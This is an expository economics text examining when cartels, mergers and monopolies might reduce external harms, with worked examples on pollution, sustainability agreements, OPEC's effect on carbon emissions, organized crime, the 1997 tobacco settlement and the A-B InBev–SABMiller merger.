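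Rasmusen (2016), in *Externalities*, compares safety rules with limits on output. In his example, competing paper mills sell 100 units of newsprint at $3 each, and each unit causes $1 of harm through water pollution. If the government limits output to 80 units, the price rises to $4. If it instead requires a device that removes all the pollution for 50 cents a unit, the mills sell 90 units at $3.50. With straight-line demand, the limit raises total surplus by $10 and the device raises it by $52.50.

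This comparison assumes that the government knows exactly how much newsprint to allow and sets the best possible limit. A cartel would set its own limit to suit its members. Rasmusen observes that a cap on output, whoever sets it, gives firms no reason to pollute less per unit and gives no one a reason to invent a better filter. He would rather the government limit emissions and let firms find the cheapest way to comply, because a rule that requires a particular device may require the wrong one.

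A government with both a safety regulator and an antitrust authority can deal with external harm and market power separately. In the beer market, requiring care and having sellers compete brings total surplus within 50 cents of the maximum.

### Agreements on output and agreements on care

Some economists have argued that firms might reduce some of the harm themselves if the law let them cooperate. *Collusion Helps Abate Environmental Pollution* (Lambertini and Mantovani, 2007) compares firms that each maximise their own profit with a cartel that maximises their joint profit. Pollution accumulates, as in the model of Dragone and colleagues. The paper finds that society may be better off with the cartel.

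*Collusion Helps Abate Environmental Externalities*, a conference version by Lambertini and Mantovani (2008), sets emissions equal to output. Firms in the model can't clean up their emissions, so a cartel can reduce pollution only by producing less. The paper also states that the cartel is better whenever the number of firms is large enough, however small the harm. This can't be right in general, because if pollution did no harm, the paper's own formulas would favour competition in the same cases. The abstract uses the more cautious "may", which is the safer reading.

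Environmental policy can also undo the benefit of such a cartel, or help create a harmful one. In *Environmental policy and stable collusion*, Benchekroun and Ray Chaudhuri find that a tax whose rate depends on accumulated pollution can make a cartel stable in an industry where a uniform tax would not. The cartel and the tax together can leave society worse off than if the government had done nothing.

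Under an official cap on emissions, cuts by some polluters can let others emit more. Dutch energy companies agreed to close five coal power plants, which made up about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The Dutch competition authority pointed out that the plants' emission permits would pass to other polluters in the European trading system, who would then emit more. Customers would have paid higher prices for cleaner local air and little or no reduction in carbon emissions.

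Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), who describe the coal case in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, model two firms that sell similar products. Each firm first invests in sustainability, such as lower emissions or better conditions for farm animals, and then chooses how much to sell. Buyers will pay more for a more sustainable product.

The firms might agree on output, on sustainability, on both or on neither. Putting one set of values into the model's formulas, and setting the levels under full competition at 100, gives these results:

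| What the two firms agree on | Sustainability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 123 | 87 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 74 | 79 |
| Sustainability only | 70 | 94 |

(The values are γ = 0.5, which makes the products moderately close substitutes, and r = 2 for the cost of investing.)

The order of the sustainability column is the same for every set of values the model allows. An agreement to be sustainable produces the least sustainability, and an output cartel produces the most.

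Firms that choose sustainability together agree to invest less in it, because they take into account the customers that one firm's cleaner product would take from the other. If they fix only output, they compete harder on sustainability, because neither can win sales simply by producing more, and a better product entitles a firm to a larger share of the cartel's sales.

Schinkel and Spiegel conclude that competition authorities may have their policy backwards, since they are willing to consider agreements on sustainability but not on output or prices. In their model, an agreement on output can even benefit buyers, but only if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap. In the example above, buyers are worse off.

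Requiring that buyers lose nothing does not help either. The cartel in the example would then have to sell as much as competing firms do. A firm's investment would no longer lead its rival to cut output, and sustainability would fall to 94, below its level without an agreement.

These findings depend heavily on their assumptions, including the order in which firms make decisions. In a model by Myles and Hashimzade, firms choose prices and environmental investment at the same time, and a cartel invests less than competing firms do. Schinkel and Spiegel get the opposite result because their firms invest first, anticipating the later cartel.

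They also assume that a firm's investment does little for its rival's reputation. If customers can't tell which of the two firms has cleaned up, each firm's investment also makes the other's product more attractive. In the example, if the rival gains more than a quarter as much as the investing firm, an agreement on sustainability raises investment above the competitive level. If the rival gains more than about 37% as much, the agreement also produces more sustainability than the output cartel does.

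The most important assumption here is that buyers will pay for sustainability. Schinkel and Spiegel say that their model leaves out people who don't buy the product, and that counting them would strengthen the case for an output cartel, because such a cartel invests the most in sustainability. That is true if buyers care about the same things as outsiders. If buyers will pay nothing to reduce a harm, the firms in the model have no reason to invest in reducing it under any of the four arrangements.

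Suppose two firms sell beer, and care again costs $1 and cuts the harm from $4 to $1. Buyers still won't pay for the care.

| What the two firms agree on | Joint profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $14.22 | $7.11 |
| Output only | $16 | $8 |
| Care only | $10.89 | $17.11 |
| Both | $12.25 | $14.88 |

The agreement on care is now by far the best for society but the worst for the firms, which would sign it only if they feared something more expensive, such as a lawsuit or a stricter law. Left to themselves, they would choose the output cartel, which raises total surplus by only 89 cents.

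An authority might allow firms to fix output on condition that they take care. The two brewers would refuse, since they would earn less than with no agreement. Three brewers would accept, because competition among three leaves them only $12 to share, and total surplus would rise from $6 to $14.88. But the authority would have to check that they were taking care, and if it could do that, it could instead enforce a care rule on all three while they kept competing, which would bring total surplus to about $17.72.

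In slides from a later talk, Schinkel (2023) suggests four questions an authority should ask before it exempts a "green" cartel. Are firms failing to clean up because the first to do so would lose out? Would the agreement solve that problem? Would firms have to keep the agreement going afterwards? Would some less restrictive means do? The brewers pass the first test, since a firm that took care alone would lose sales to its rivals. They fail the last wherever the government can require care.

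## The oil cartel and carbon emissions

Requiring sellers to take care works well when care removes most of the harm. Oil producers can do less to reduce the harm from carbon emissions, because more than 80% of the carbon dioxide from oil comes from burning the fuel, which releases about the same amount whoever pumped it. There is also no worldwide carbon tax. Both facts make oil a favourable case for the second-best argument. Asker and colleagues tried to measure how much carbon dioxide market power in oil has kept out of the atmosphere.

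### Simulating a competitive oil market

Nobody can observe what the oil market would have looked like without a cartel, so the researchers simulated it. The Norwegian consultancy Rystad Energy supplied data on yearly output, costs and reserves for almost every oil field in the world from 1970 to 2021. The analysis covers about 15,000 fields that produced oil in those years and 26,000 that did not. The researchers calculated each producing field's cost per barrel by dividing its spending by its output. For fields that had never produced, they used the oil price at which Rystad expected the field to break even.

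In the simulation, all owners take the price as given, and the cheapest fields produce first. Owners can pump no more than a tenth of most fields' reserves in a year, because faster pumping can make the pressure in the wells collapse. They can also leave oil in the ground and sell it later. The price therefore has to rise just fast enough that the owner of the most expensive field in use gains nothing by waiting.

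Oil would have been cheaper in this market, so people would have burned more of it. To estimate how much more, the researchers needed price changes that came from supply, because an economic boom raises both prices and consumption. They ranked each year's barrels from lowest to highest cost and used the cost of the 15-billionth barrel to track shifts in supply.

They estimate that a $1 rise in price reduces world consumption by about 70 million barrels a year. This is a weak response. *Pump it?* (De Cannière, 2025) uses the same method and finds that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by only about 1.6%.

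The researchers used engineering estimates of the carbon dioxide released in extracting and refining each country's oil, and added a fixed amount for burning it. The total is about 0.54 tonnes for a barrel from Saudi Arabia, 0.57 for one from the United States and 0.63 for one from Canada.

### Less oil, but dirtier oil

An oil cartel affects emissions in two ways. It raises the price of oil, so people burn less and emissions fall. This is the volume effect. It also shifts production from cleaner fields inside the cartel to dirtier fields outside it, which raises emissions. This is the composition effect.

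Economists call the producers outside the cartel a competitive fringe. These producers take the cartel's price as given and produce more when it cuts back, as outsiders might if some AI developers slowed down. Their oil is usually dirtier than the cartel's because it tends to be heavier and harder to extract, but there are exceptions. Extracting oil in Algeria, an OPEC member, releases about six times as much carbon per barrel as in Denmark, partly because Algerian producers burn off so much unwanted gas.

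Asker and colleagues estimate that from 1970 to 2021 the actual market released 67.7 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide than the competitive one would have. That is about four years of the oil industry's current emissions, and their climate models imply that it prevented between 0.02 and 0.03°C of warming. If each tonne does $250 of harm, the effects are worth:

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Volume: less oil burned | $5,586 billion |
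| Composition: dirtier oil | −$1,512 billion |
| Net climate gain | $4,073 billion |

(The first two figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

At $190 a tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of the harm, the net gain is $3,095 billion. The true composition loss is probably larger than the table shows, because the researchers had only national average emissions and so missed differences between fields in the same country. The abstract of the March 2025 revision by Asker and colleagues gives the same headline figures.

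Multiplying 67.7 billion tonnes by $250 gives $16.9 trillion, about four times the published gain. The published figure is a present value, which gives less weight to later years. The study's totals fit a discount rate of about 5% a year from 1970, so a tonne avoided in 2010 counts about an eighth as much as one avoided in 1970. NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC's Collusive Behavior* (2025), a summary from the US research organisation that issued the paper, says the researchers valued carbon dioxide at about $60 a ton. That figure appears to be the discounted gain divided by the undiscounted tonnage.

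### Whether the climate gain exceeds the economic cost

According to the study's abstract, the climate gain outweighs the loss from "distorted production allocation". Economists call this loss misallocation, and it occurs when expensive fields produce oil while cheaper ones produce less than they could. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, put the cost of producing a barrel at about $3 in Saudi Arabia's largest field and $24 in the shale of North Dakota. The abstract's comparison leaves out another loss from the cartel, the deadweight loss from oil that people would have bought at a competitive price.

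In *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimated the misallocation at $744 billion between 1970 and 2014 and attributed 14% to 22% of it, or at most $163 billion, to market power. The climate study cites the same article for a loss of $916 billion. The climate gain is far larger than any of these figures.

The total cost is harder to estimate. According to the introduction to the climate study, the climate gain also exceeds the total loss from market power. However, Asker's *The Economic Cost of OPEC's Control of Global Oil* puts OPEC's total cost between 1970 and 2014 at $5.7 trillion, about 85% of it from oil that went unsold. Subtracting a climate gain of $4.1 trillion would leave a net loss to society of $1.6 trillion. The gain would match the cost if each tonne of carbon dioxide did about $350 of harm.

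But a rough check with the half-markup rule suggests that these two totals are probably not comparable. In a snapshot of 2012, the researchers put actual output at 29 billion barrels and competitive output at 32 billion. On their demand curve, a shortfall of 3 billion barrels raises the price about $43 above the competitive level, so the missing barrels were worth, on average, about $21 more to buyers than they would have cost. At $250 a tonne, each would also have done about $136 of harm, more than six times as much. Even in 1980, when the actual price was $95 and the simulated competitive price was $11, the harm avoided was more than three times the deadweight loss.

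In the published totals, by contrast, the $5.6 trillion volume gain is only slightly larger than the $4.8 trillion lost on unsold oil. With straight-line demand, both figures could be right on the same basis only if oil had typically sold for more than $200 a barrel above the competitive price, which it never did. The most likely explanation is that Asker discounted later years much less, or not at all, in calculating the $5.7 trillion. Without discounting, the climate gain is $16.9 trillion, about three times the cost. So the claim in the study's introduction is probably right if a tonne does $250 of harm, but the published figures aren't enough to establish it.

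Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues (2026), in *When OPEC Leads and the Fringe Follows*, calculate both the climate gain and the economic cost of a cartel in a single model that projects forward from recent oil reserves. In their main case, a cartel of all OPEC members reduces climate damage from $37.4 trillion under competition to $33.5 trillion, a gain of $3.9 trillion. But buyers and producers together lose $9.3 trillion, so society is $5.4 trillion worse off.

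Much of the difference between these seemingly opposite verdicts comes from how the two teams value the harm from carbon. Benchekroun and colleagues assume $250 of harm per tonne of carbon, or only about $68 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The firms in the model ignore this harm, so assuming a higher value would change only the size of the climate gain. The cartel's net effect on welfare would be zero at about $160 per tonne of carbon dioxide and positive at $190 or $250.

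Climate damage also depends on how much of the world's oil the cartel controls. When Benchekroun and colleagues include only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in the cartel, the damage is $36.8 trillion, slightly higher than the $36.7 trillion under competition. Most of the oil then belongs to producers outside the cartel, whose fields are dirtier on average, and the composition effect cancels the volume effect. In an earlier model by three of the same economists, the composition effect outweighed the volume effect even in the main case.

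None of these totals includes the money that moves from buyers to producers. In 2012, an extra $43 on each of 29 billion barrels would have cost buyers about $1.2 trillion, while the climate gain from the unsold oil was about $400 billion. The transfer cancels out in total surplus, but people in oil-importing countries have little reason to treat it as neutral, since most of the money goes abroad. Asker and colleagues accept that a full assessment of OPEC would have to account for such transfers.

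### How much of the effect comes from OPEC

The simulated market has no cartel, but it also has no wars, production taxes, fuel subsidies or political limits on drilling. The gap between the actual and simulated markets therefore includes, for example, the oil that Iran and Iraq didn't pump because of their war in the early 1980s. The 67.7 billion tonnes measure the combined effect of every difference between the two markets. The study's abstract attributes the whole amount to OPEC's market power, but the method can't separate that effect from the others.

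Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that OPEC acts as a cartel at all. He tested four things that a working cartel should do, focusing on the period after 1982, when OPEC began to set production quotas:

- New members should slow their production. In fact, their output grew at almost the same rate after they joined as before.
- Members should keep to their quotas. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, and its nine main members pumped 10% more than their quotas on average.
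- Production should follow changes in the quotas. Colgan found that it did not.
- Members should pump less than similar countries outside OPEC. Colgan found no significant difference after allowing for other influences on production.

Cheating alone doesn't show that the quotas are useless, because a country that exceeds its quota may still pump less than it would without one. The other results are stronger evidence that they are. But Colgan thinks Saudi Arabia probably has some market power of its own, and Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's data support this. In 2014, Saudi Arabia was depleting its active fields at close to half the rate of the average field outside OPEC, even though its oil was among the cheapest in the world to extract. The effect on the climate is the same whether an agreement or one large producer's own decision keeps the oil in the ground.

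Other economists treat OPEC as a weak cartel or a single dominant seller. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, models it as a dominant producer facing rivals who take the price as given. De Cannière estimated how fully OPEC's core members used their joint market power between 1990 and 2019. On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), she found a value of 0.17, rising slightly over the period. The estimate can't separate weak cooperation from other reasons output might differ from the cartel's best plan, but it fits Colgan's view better than the view that OPEC is all-powerful.

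The United Arab Emirates provided a partial test when it left OPEC on 1 May 2026. According to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), it pumped 3.9 million barrels a day in September, about 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed. In February it had pumped about 3.4 million, close to that quota. The state oil company disputes these figures, but they suggest that the quota had limited the country's output.

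The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 makes this hard to interpret, because high prices gave any country that could still export a reason to pump more. The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026) reports that OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, left its December targets unchanged when oil was trading above $117 a barrel. Most of the group's remaining members in the region pumped less than their quotas in September, so the war was limiting their output more than the quotas were. A study that attributed the whole gap between this price and a competitive one to OPEC would greatly overstate OPEC's effect.

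### Delay and prevention

If a brewer sells less beer this year, the unsold beer is never brewed, but oil that a producer doesn't sell stays in the ground, where somebody can burn it later. A cartel that controls an exhaustible resource therefore mostly delays the harm.

Suppose the world has 8 barrels of oil that cost nothing to extract and can be sold in either of two periods. In each period the price is 10 − q dollars when sellers offer q barrels. A dollar in the second period is worth 80 cents in the first.

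Competing owners sell in whichever period pays better, until a barrel earns the same in both after discounting. They sell about 4.7 barrels in the first period and 3.3 in the second. A monopolist also takes into account that selling another barrel lowers the price of its others, and this loss is larger in the first period, when it sells more. It therefore moves some sales to the second period, selling about 4.1 barrels and then 3.9. This delays the use of just over half a barrel, but the carbon from all 8 barrels still ends up in the atmosphere.

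If each barrel does $4 of harm whenever anyone burns it, delaying a barrel avoids 80 cents of harm, because harm in the second period counts for a fifth less. If a cheap clean fuel unexpectedly replaces oil before the second period begins, the monopolist's extra half-barrel stays in the ground for good, and each barrel left there avoids the full $4 of harm.

The oil cartel is the original setting of the saying about the monopolist and the environmentalist, often attributed to Milton Friedman. De Cannière credits a different version, that "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend", to a 1974 article by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal on how quickly to use up an exhaustible resource. A monopolist makes the resource last longer, which suits a conservationist worried about running out. Someone worried about climate change wants some of the oil left in the ground, but in the simplest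 models of resource extraction a monopolist eventually extracts it all.

Asker and colleagues acknowledge that market power mainly affects when producers release carbon. But they count emissions only up to 2021, so their total treats the carbon in oil still in the ground then as avoided. This hardly affects their result, because their discounting gives little weight to emissions so long after 1970. Even if producers had released the whole 67.7 billion tonnes in 2022, the climate gain would have fallen by only about $1.2 trillion.

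The result is much more fragile if a tonne does more harm the later it is released. De Cannière, for example, assumes that the harm grows by 3% a year. If the harm grew at the discount rate, a delayed tonne would do as much discounted harm as an immediate one, so delay alone would have no benefit.

Delay helps most if the world stops using oil before the supply runs out. De Cannière cites an estimate that over a third of the oil reserves known in 2015 must stay in the ground for an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. If clean energy becomes cheap enough to leave that much oil unsold, some of the barrels that OPEC held back will never be burned.

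If governments instead set a fixed limit on total future emissions and used all of it, OPEC's past restraint would let people emit more later, as with the permits from the Dutch coal plants. The benefit would be a slower and cheaper move away from fossil fuels, with little or no reduction in warming. The emissions avoided since 1970 equal about 18% of what the world could still emit after 2022 with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

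### What a carbon tax does to the cartel

OPEC's restraint also depends on its members expecting to sell the oil they hold back later. If they expect a carbon tax to rise steeply, oil in the ground loses value, and they have a reason to sell it sooner. Economists call this the green paradox, because a policy meant to reduce emissions can raise them for a while.

De Cannière simulated carbon taxes that start at $50 a tonne in 2020. For about the first 15 years, oil prices in her model are lower under a tax that rises by 5% or 10% a year than under one that stays at $50. In the long run, the rising tax reduces emissions because it makes some oil too expensive to be worth extracting.

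Most of the early increase in production comes from the cartel, whose oil is cheaper to extract. This pushes out some high-cost producers and reduces misallocation. When the tax rises by 10% a year, market power adds $50 billion to production costs, compared with $193 billion under a flat tax with the same average. A rising tax can therefore reduce the damage from market power as well as from carbon.

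De Cannière also calculated the best tax for different degrees of market power, assuming that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of harm in 2020 and that this grows by 3% a year:

| Market | Best starting tax, per tonne | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition | $190 | 3% |
| OPEC as it has behaved | $173 | 3.3% |
| A perfect cartel | $50 | 5.5% |

As Buchanan argued, the best tax is lower when sellers have market power. But OPEC's actual behavior lowers the $190 starting tax by only $17. A perfect cartel would lower it far more, and the tax would then have to rise faster to discourage the cartel from holding back its cheap oil.

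With the best tax in place, total surplus is about 0.1% lower with OPEC than under competition, and 1.6% lower with a perfect cartel. Once a government can tax carbon properly, a cartel adds no benefit, so the misallocation it causes is a pure loss. Much of the revenue the tax would have raised also goes to oil producers instead.

Benchekroun and colleagues likewise find that the best tax is below the full harm. In their main case, the cartel moves first but can't commit to future prices, and each tonne of carbon does $250 of harm. A tax of about $150 per tonne brings total surplus within 0.02% of the best possible outcome. A higher tax reduces total surplus, because the cartel is already slowing the use of oil.

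### Electricity that already costs too much

All these results depend on the price of oil being too low to cover its harm. But the price of electricity can be too high. Asker and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Severin Borenstein and James Bushnell, "Do Two Electricity Pricing Wrongs Make a Right?", which found that regulated US electricity prices were often higher than the full cost to society, including pollution, of supplying one more unit. A 2010 study by Lucas Davis and Erich Muehlegger found the same for natural gas.

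The markup on electricity can arise without a cartel. Utilities have large fixed costs, such as power lines, that hardly change when a customer uses a little more electricity, and they usually recover much of these costs through the price of each unit.

Suppose that an extra unit of electricity costs 5 cents to supply and does 5 cents of harm, but the utility charges 17 cents. The 12-cent markup is more than twice the harm, so by the half-markup rule customers use so little electricity that society would be better off if the utility sold it at cost, with nothing added for the pollution. A carbon tax that raised the price further would make things worse, unless it also led the utility to generate cleaner power. The high price may also increase pollution elsewhere, because it gives people a reason to keep their petrol cars and gas boilers.

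## Proposals to let harmful industries concentrate, and the objections

Antitrust authorities could not have stopped OPEC's member governments from holding back oil, but they can block companies' mergers and prosecute their cartels. Hemel's proposal, which he calls Pigouvian concentration, is that the authorities sometimes leave the makers of harmful goods alone. His main example is beer. Others had already made similar proposals for crime and cigarettes.

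### A monopoly in crime

Taxes are the usual remedy for external harm, but governments can't easily tax an illegal trade. An article on the competition-policy blog Truth on the Market uses Colombian drug cartels as its example. A cartel traffics less than competing dealers would, to keep its prices high.

Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime* (published the next year with a question mark in the title), argued that some monopoly in crime has advantages. In the beer market, one seller sold 4 units where two rivals would have sold about 5.3. If drug gangs behave similarly, police who split one gang into two could increase the trade they want to suppress. Buchanan also argued that, beyond some point, extra spending on police no longer reduces crime in proportion, and a few large groups are then cheaper to watch than many small ones.

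Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain (2006), in *Gangs and Crime Deterrence*, later modelled a market in which the number of gangs depends on how strictly the police enforce the law. Tougher enforcement reduces crime if the number of gangs is fixed, but it can increase the number of competing gangs, and total illegal output may then rise while the price falls. They offer this as one explanation for the poor results of the war on drugs.

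Backhaus (1979), in *Defending organized crime?*, objected that a syndicate is likely to have lower costs than small gangs. Criminals can't go to court when a partner breaks an agreement, so they have to enforce their contracts themselves, and a large organization can do that more cheaply. Backhaus thought these lower costs would probably increase total crime.

Which of them is right depends on how much a syndicate cuts costs. Suppose that buyers value an illegal product as they valued beer, and that each unit costs small gangs $8 to supply. Competing gangs sell 2 units at $8 each. A syndicate that cuts the cost to $4 sells 3 units at $7, more than the gangs did, even with a $3 markup. If it cuts the cost only to $7, it sells 1.5 units, fewer than the gangs did, as Buchanan would expect. The syndicate sells more than the gangs only if it cuts the cost below $6.

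Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, reconsidered the proposal for victimless crimes, where corrupt police sell criminals the right to operate in their district. A bribe on every sale raises the price as a tax would, so a market with many gangs may already sell less than a fully competitive one. The police can also sell one gang an exclusive right, but only if no other agency can enforce the law there. By the 1980s, American enforcement agencies had overlapping powers, which made exclusivity hard to guarantee.

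Backhaus (1980) accepted part of the idea. *Kein Aufruf zur Verteidigung des organisierten Verbrechens* (roughly, "No Call to Defend Organized Crime") argued that encouraging certain kinds of organized crime could suppress more crime than it added.

### Cigarettes and the 1997 settlement

The argument is easier to check for cigarettes, which are legal and have public prices. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of American Tobacco, which dominated the industry. Gulbrandsen and Skeath (1999), in *Would Big Tobacco Have Been Better?*, examined how the break-up affected social welfare. Their model shows that monopoly can be the better market structure. They also roughly estimated the tax needed to cover the external harm from cigarettes and compared it with 1990s taxes.

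It is hard to tell how the break-up affected smoking. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) reproduces official figures showing that Americans smoked 3.6 billion cigarettes in 1905, 8.6 billion in 1910, 17.9 billion in 1915 and 44.6 billion in 1920. Consumption more than doubled in each five-year period, including the one before the break-up. An intact American Tobacco might have slowed that growth, but we can't tell from these totals by how much. The judges could not have weighed the harm, because the main evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer came about forty years later.

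Several legal scholars have since questioned antitrust enforcement against tobacco companies. Hemel counts Daniel Crane's 2005 article "Harmful Output in the Antitrust Domain" among the works suggesting that such enforcement might be misguided. Abramson's *Let Them Eat Smoke* proposed a carefully tailored exemption from antitrust law because it could reduce smoking and healthcare costs. The O'Neill Institute's *Competing to smoke when antitrust law undermines the public health* also criticizes merger control. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let Reynolds American merge with Lorillard only if Reynolds sold four of its brands, partly to reduce the risk of higher cigarette prices.

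The United States came closest to such an exemption in June 1997, when the largest cigarette companies reached a settlement with most state attorneys general and the trial lawyers suing them. The companies would settle the lawsuits cheaply in return for annual payments, funded by higher cigarette prices. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the deal would cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profits and bring governments about $13 billion. In their view, it "facilitated collusion among the companies to raise prices".

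Cigarette companies could have raised $13 billion from smokers while losing only about $1 billion in profit, because smokers respond weakly to price. By most estimates, a 10% rise in price would reduce sales by about 4%. To raise the $13 billion, the companies would have had to add a little over 60 cents to a pack that cost $1.90. Sales would have fallen by about 13%, and a 13% fall in the industry's $7.9 billion profit would have been about $1 billion.

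Cigarette companies had found it difficult to keep prices high on their own. In 1993 Philip Morris tried to raise the price of discount cigarettes, but two rivals did not cooperate enough, and it responded by cutting the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack. A settlement avoids this problem. A speech on the FTC website, which gives the speaker's personal view, notes that each state settlement raised every company's costs by the same amount and that prices rose at once. The speaker worried that other industries would use settlements in the same way. For example, an environmental group might sue all the companies in a coal oligopoly over global warming and then settle with them on similar terms.

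The companies also wanted immunity from antitrust law so that they could carry out the settlement together. The FTC objected in its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* that about two-thirds of any extra revenue from this coordination would go to manufacturers as excess profit. If Congress wanted higher prices to deter underage smokers, it could demand larger annual payments instead. This is the usual argument for a tax over a cartel, and it was strong here because the payments had already been proposed.

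Congress never approved the deal. The Senate turned it into a tougher bill, which failed in June 1998 after the companies attacked it in television advertisements as a huge tax increase. In November the companies reached a smaller agreement with the states.

A full cartel would have raised prices much further than the settlement did. In 1997 a pack of cigarettes cost about $1.01 to make and sell, and 56 cents of tax and 33 cents of profit brought the price to $1.90. Assuming straight-line demand that matches smokers' response to price, a perfect cartel would have charged roughly $4. The gap between price and cost, which consists of tax and profit, would have grown from 89 cents to about $3.10. By the averaging rule for mergers, society would have gained only if each pack did more than about $2 of harm.

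The harm to outsiders was probably well below that. Bulow and Klemperer cite a review whose best estimate was 33 cents a pack, less than smokers already paid in tax, and Viscusi, who concluded that smokers save society money by dying younger. Hanson and Logue proposed a tax of at least $7 a pack, but because they thought smokers misjudge the damage to themselves. Economists call such damage an internality, not external harm, because it falls on the buyer. On these estimates, the case for a cigarette cartel depends almost entirely on counting it.

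### The merger of A-B InBev and SABMiller

In October 2015 Anheuser-Busch InBev, the maker of Budweiser, agreed to buy its rival SABMiller for $104 billion. The two companies controlled 70% of the US beer market. The Justice Department sued in July 2016, arguing that the merger would raise prices, and announced a settlement the same day. A-B InBev could complete the purchase if it gave up SABMiller's entire US business, most of which went to Molson Coors for $12 billion. Hemel thinks the department should have let A-B InBev keep the American brands.

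His estimate of 85 cents of external harm per drink comes from a 2005 study of the brewing industry, which put the cost of health care, lost productivity and car crashes at 58 cents in 1998. He also cites an estimate of $2.05 a drink for 2010 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That includes costs that drinkers bear themselves, and governments bore only about 83 cents of it.

A third estimate, by Holley Shafer, counts only the costs to governments and leaves out people injured by drunk drivers. It still implies that taxes would have to rise by about 84 cents a drink, from about 9 cents by Shafer's figures.

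Hemel doesn't estimate how large the brewers' markups already were or how much the merger would have raised American prices. His verdict relies on the judgement that beer is much too cheap, which is reasonable if the estimates of harm are roughly right. Suppose taxes and markups already added 60 cents to the price of a drink. With 85 cents of harm per drink and straight-line demand, the merger could have raised the price by up to 50 cents before it made society worse off. That would have been a very large increase, since the two wheat beers he priced in Chicago cost about $1 each.

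Hemel agrees that a tax would be better but thinks politics often rules it out. A legislature usually has to pass a tax, and voters dislike the word "tax". The people who would benefit are also hard to organize, since nobody knows in advance that a drunk driver will hit them. An authority can allow a merger simply by doing nothing. Customers or rivals could still sue, but Hemel reports that the last time a private lawsuit blocked an approved merger may have been in 1985, in another case about beer.

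A merger also divides the industry, which would unite against a tax. A-B InBev and SABMiller supported their deal, while independent craft brewers lobbied Congress against it.

### Misjudging the harm

Antitrust authorities have long experience measuring market power. Under Hemel's proposal, they would also have to judge how much harm each drink or cigarette does and how much a merger would reduce sales.

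Hemel replies that an authority can do good without finding the exact best level of output, because when an industry produces far too much, the first cuts in output do the most good. Health and environmental agencies could help it estimate the harm. It would also save the cost of fighting the mergers it allowed.

That saving is probably small compared with the loss from a wrong decision. Hemel gives an example in which people buy 5 beers, the best number is 4, and a merger would reduce sales to 2, raising the deadweight loss from 50 cents to $2.

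His reply also assumes that the authority knows whether more or less competition would be better. It probably does for beer. For cigarettes in 1997, estimates ranged from a small benefit to $7 of harm a pack, and most of the disagreement was about whether to count the harm that smokers do to themselves, which antitrust officials have no special competence to settle.

A higher price discourages harmless purchases as well as harmful ones. Hemel raises this problem with legal work, some of which is useful and some of which only moves money from one client to another. He compares taxing all of it to a sales tax on pharmacies that sell both cigarettes and medicines. A beer merger poses a milder version of the problem, since it raises the price for people who drink at home as well as for those who drink and then drive.

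### Buyers pay and owners profit

A dollar counts equally in total surplus whoever receives it. To show how much this matters, Hemel divides the people in his beer example into a poorer class, which drinks the beer, and a richer class, which drinks cognac and owns the brewery. He assumes that the two classes share the harm from drunk driving equally and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

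| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer class: gain from buying beer | $32 | $8 |
| Poorer class: harm | −$16 | −$8 |
| Richer class: harm | −$16 | −$8 |
| Richer class: profit | $0 | $16 |
| Total surplus | $0 | $8 |
| Welfare, counting a rich person's dollar as half | 8 | 4 |

Monopoly raises total surplus by $8 but cuts welfare in half. Economists often reply that antitrust should maximize total surplus and leave its distribution to taxes and benefits. Hemel can't rely on that reply, because his proposal is meant for cases where a tax is politically impossible.

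He suggests that a tax on the brewery's excess profits might pass even where a beer tax would not, because drinkers would have little reason to oppose it. The tax would not raise the price of beer, because the monopolist earns the most by selling 4 beers even if it has to hand over half of its profit. In the example, moving $9 from the richer class to the poorer one would raise welfare under monopoly to 8.5, slightly more than under competition.

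The result also depends on the numbers used. If a rich person's dollar counts for more than two-thirds of a poor person's, monopoly is better even without a transfer. If the poorer class suffers all the harm, monopoly and competition tie at Hemel's original weights. Hemel observes that the answer might differ between port and malt liquor, or in a city like São Paulo, where some rich people travel by helicopter and so avoid drunk drivers.

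A state monopoly would also keep the profit out of private hands. Hemel counts 17 US states that control wholesale sales of spirits, 11 of which also control retail sales. But he doubts that many more would follow, because a new state monopoly would meet the same opposition as a tax. A state might also come to depend on the profit and set the most profitable price rather than the best one for society.

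Hemel also replies that higher prices may help drinkers and smokers who would otherwise damage their own health. But higher prices help only those who cut back. When a 10% price rise reduces cigarette sales by only 4%, most smokers keep smoking and pay more.

### Rewarding new harmful products

If authorities tolerate high profits in harmful industries, entrepreneurs may invent more harmful products in the hope of earning them. Existing companies might make their products more harmful to qualify for more market power. Likewise, a brewer that found a way to reduce the harm from beer could lose the authorities' tolerance of its high profits.

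Hemel thinks the effect could go either way. Weaker enforcement might deter newcomers, because established companies could drive them out more easily. Research on whether concentrated industries innovate more is inconclusive.

Patents on harmful inventions pose a similar dilemma. Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson have argued that such patents can be useful, because the owner's monopoly restricts use of the invention. But governments grant patents to encourage invention, so allowing them for harmful inventions may also lead to more of those inventions.

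Trademarks on ethnic slurs raise the same question. Omri Ben-Shahar argues that registering a slur reduces its use, since only the owner can then put it on merchandise. Hemel points out that a sports team denied registration might drop the name because it could no longer profit from it.

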